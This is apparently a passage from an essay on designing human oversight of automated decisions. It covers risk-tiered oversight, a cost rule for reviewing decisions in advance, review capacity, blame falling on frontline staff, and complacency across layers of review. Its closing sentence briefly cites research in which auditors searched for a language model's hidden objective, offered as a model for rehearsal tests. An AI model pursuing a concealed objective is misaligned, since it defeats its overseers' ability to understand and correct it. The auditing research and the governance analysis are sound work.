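Most proposed rules for choosing a form of oversight start from risk. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) propose that an organisation describe how a system could affect people, assess the risk and then choose from the three models of 2019. People take part in decisions when the risk is medium or high and monitor the system when the risk is low. Humans in command keep the final say in sensitive areas such as public policy. In a clinical trial, for example, a researcher would confirm the software's choice of participants, while the software would process reports of non-serious side effects on its own and pass on any it could not handle.

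A simple risk scale is easy to apply, but the risk level does not show whether a person can carry out the oversight. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest monitoring for financial fraud detection, which is practical with millions of transactions, although a wrongly blocked account can leave someone unable to pay the rent. They also acknowledge that human review may cause harmful delay in an emergency, where a simple risk scale would most strongly require it.

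Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed eighteen senior practitioners about AI in software engineering in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. They describe an organisation on eight dimensions drawn from the interviews rather than on a single scale. These dimensions include how much authority the organisation's AI agents have and how people oversee them. They argue that more oversight is not always better, and that an organisation should match the agents' authority to its other safeguards because a mismatch creates either danger or needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

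One of their interviewees, who works on driver assistance, aims for a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour. A person who watched a system that met this target for 2,000 hours a year would wait 50,000 years on average to see it fail. Confidence in it has to come from design and testing, however high the stakes are.

Stakes and reversibility can go into a rough rule for when to check a decision in advance. Let $e$ be the chance that an output is wrong, $k$ the share of errors that a reviewer catches, $H$ the harm from an error, and $u$ the share of that harm that a later correction could not undo. If a review costs $c$, checking in advance is worthwhile when

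$$e\,k\,u\,H > c$$

Suppose the benefits agency's reviews take 12 minutes and cost €10, the model is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of the errors. If wrongly stopping a family's payments does €2,000 of harm, half of it irreversible because the family falls behind on its rent, each review prevents €20 of harm on average. The agency should check these decisions first. If the model only triggers a reminder letter, and a wrong letter does €20 of harm, each review prevents 20 cents. The agency should send the letters and check a sample afterwards. (The rule leaves out mistaken overrides, which can cancel the gain.)

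The number of cases limits how thoroughly the agency can review each one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates reviews that check between one and twelve categories of information per case, with review time rising in proportion to the number of categories. In the same number of hours, staff who check all twelve can review only a twelfth as many cases as staff who check one. If the agency can't review every suspension properly, it should suspend fewer payments.

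When outcomes take a long time to appear, more of the oversight has to happen before launch. If the agency makes 5,000 decisions a year and learns the results after two years, a fault can affect 10,000 people before the first evidence arrives. Starting with 500 decisions a year would reduce that to 1,000, but it would give the analysts less data.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation that built it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. The safety driver in the Uber accident, whose car warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact, is a good example.

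The person nearest to the failure is not always an employee. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that patients as well as clinicians may become scapegoats for failures of medical AI. In the childcare scandal, officials blamed the parents.

At the benefits agency, responsibility should go to whoever could have noticed and fixed the fault. If a caseworker has 12 minutes and the full file but doesn't open it, the mistake is hers. If her manager gives her 200 files a day, the manager is responsible for most of what she misses. If the model was trained on a bad label, even an attentive caseworker could not have corrected the scores, so the people who approved the label should answer for them. Before launch, the agency can list who is responsible for each kind of fault and check that each person has the information and authority to act, so that no one is blamed for a fault they couldn't have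 fixed.

Caseworkers should still answer for the part of the work that they control.

### When each layer relies on the others

Several layers of oversight may also make everyone less careful. Suppose three people check a decision independently and each misses 20% of errors. Together they miss 0.8%. But if each relaxes because the other two are there, and misses 60%, together they miss 21.6%, slightly more than one attentive person would.

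The Dutch cases give this objection some support. Several official bodies approved Smart Check before anyone had tried it on live applications, and the courts that accepted the tax administration's strict rule gave officials a reason to keep applying it. Faults can also spread between layers. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this a cross-layer cascade. For example, the benefits agency's over-searched district gets higher scores, which send investigators back there, where they produce more labels.

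Yet the four levels mostly catch different faults. Each of the four faults in the ranking model is clearly visible at one level, and would go unnoticed if the agency cut that level to make the others more careful. The objection applies better to repeated checks of the same evidence. For example, one person with enough time may well do better than three officials reading the same file in turn.

People at one level can still rely wrongly on those at another, for instance when developers accept a doubtful label because caseworkers will review the results. One remedy is to require the people at each level to justify their decisions as if no later check existed. Another is to extend planted test cases to every level. The agency could put a corrupted batch into a trial run, or feed its analysts a slowly changing mix of invented claims, and time how long staff take to notice. The bad label is the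 hardest to rehearse, because someone would have to train a spare model on labels known to be biased and ask auditors to find the problem without telling them what it is, much as researchers at Anthropic did with a language model's hidden objective.
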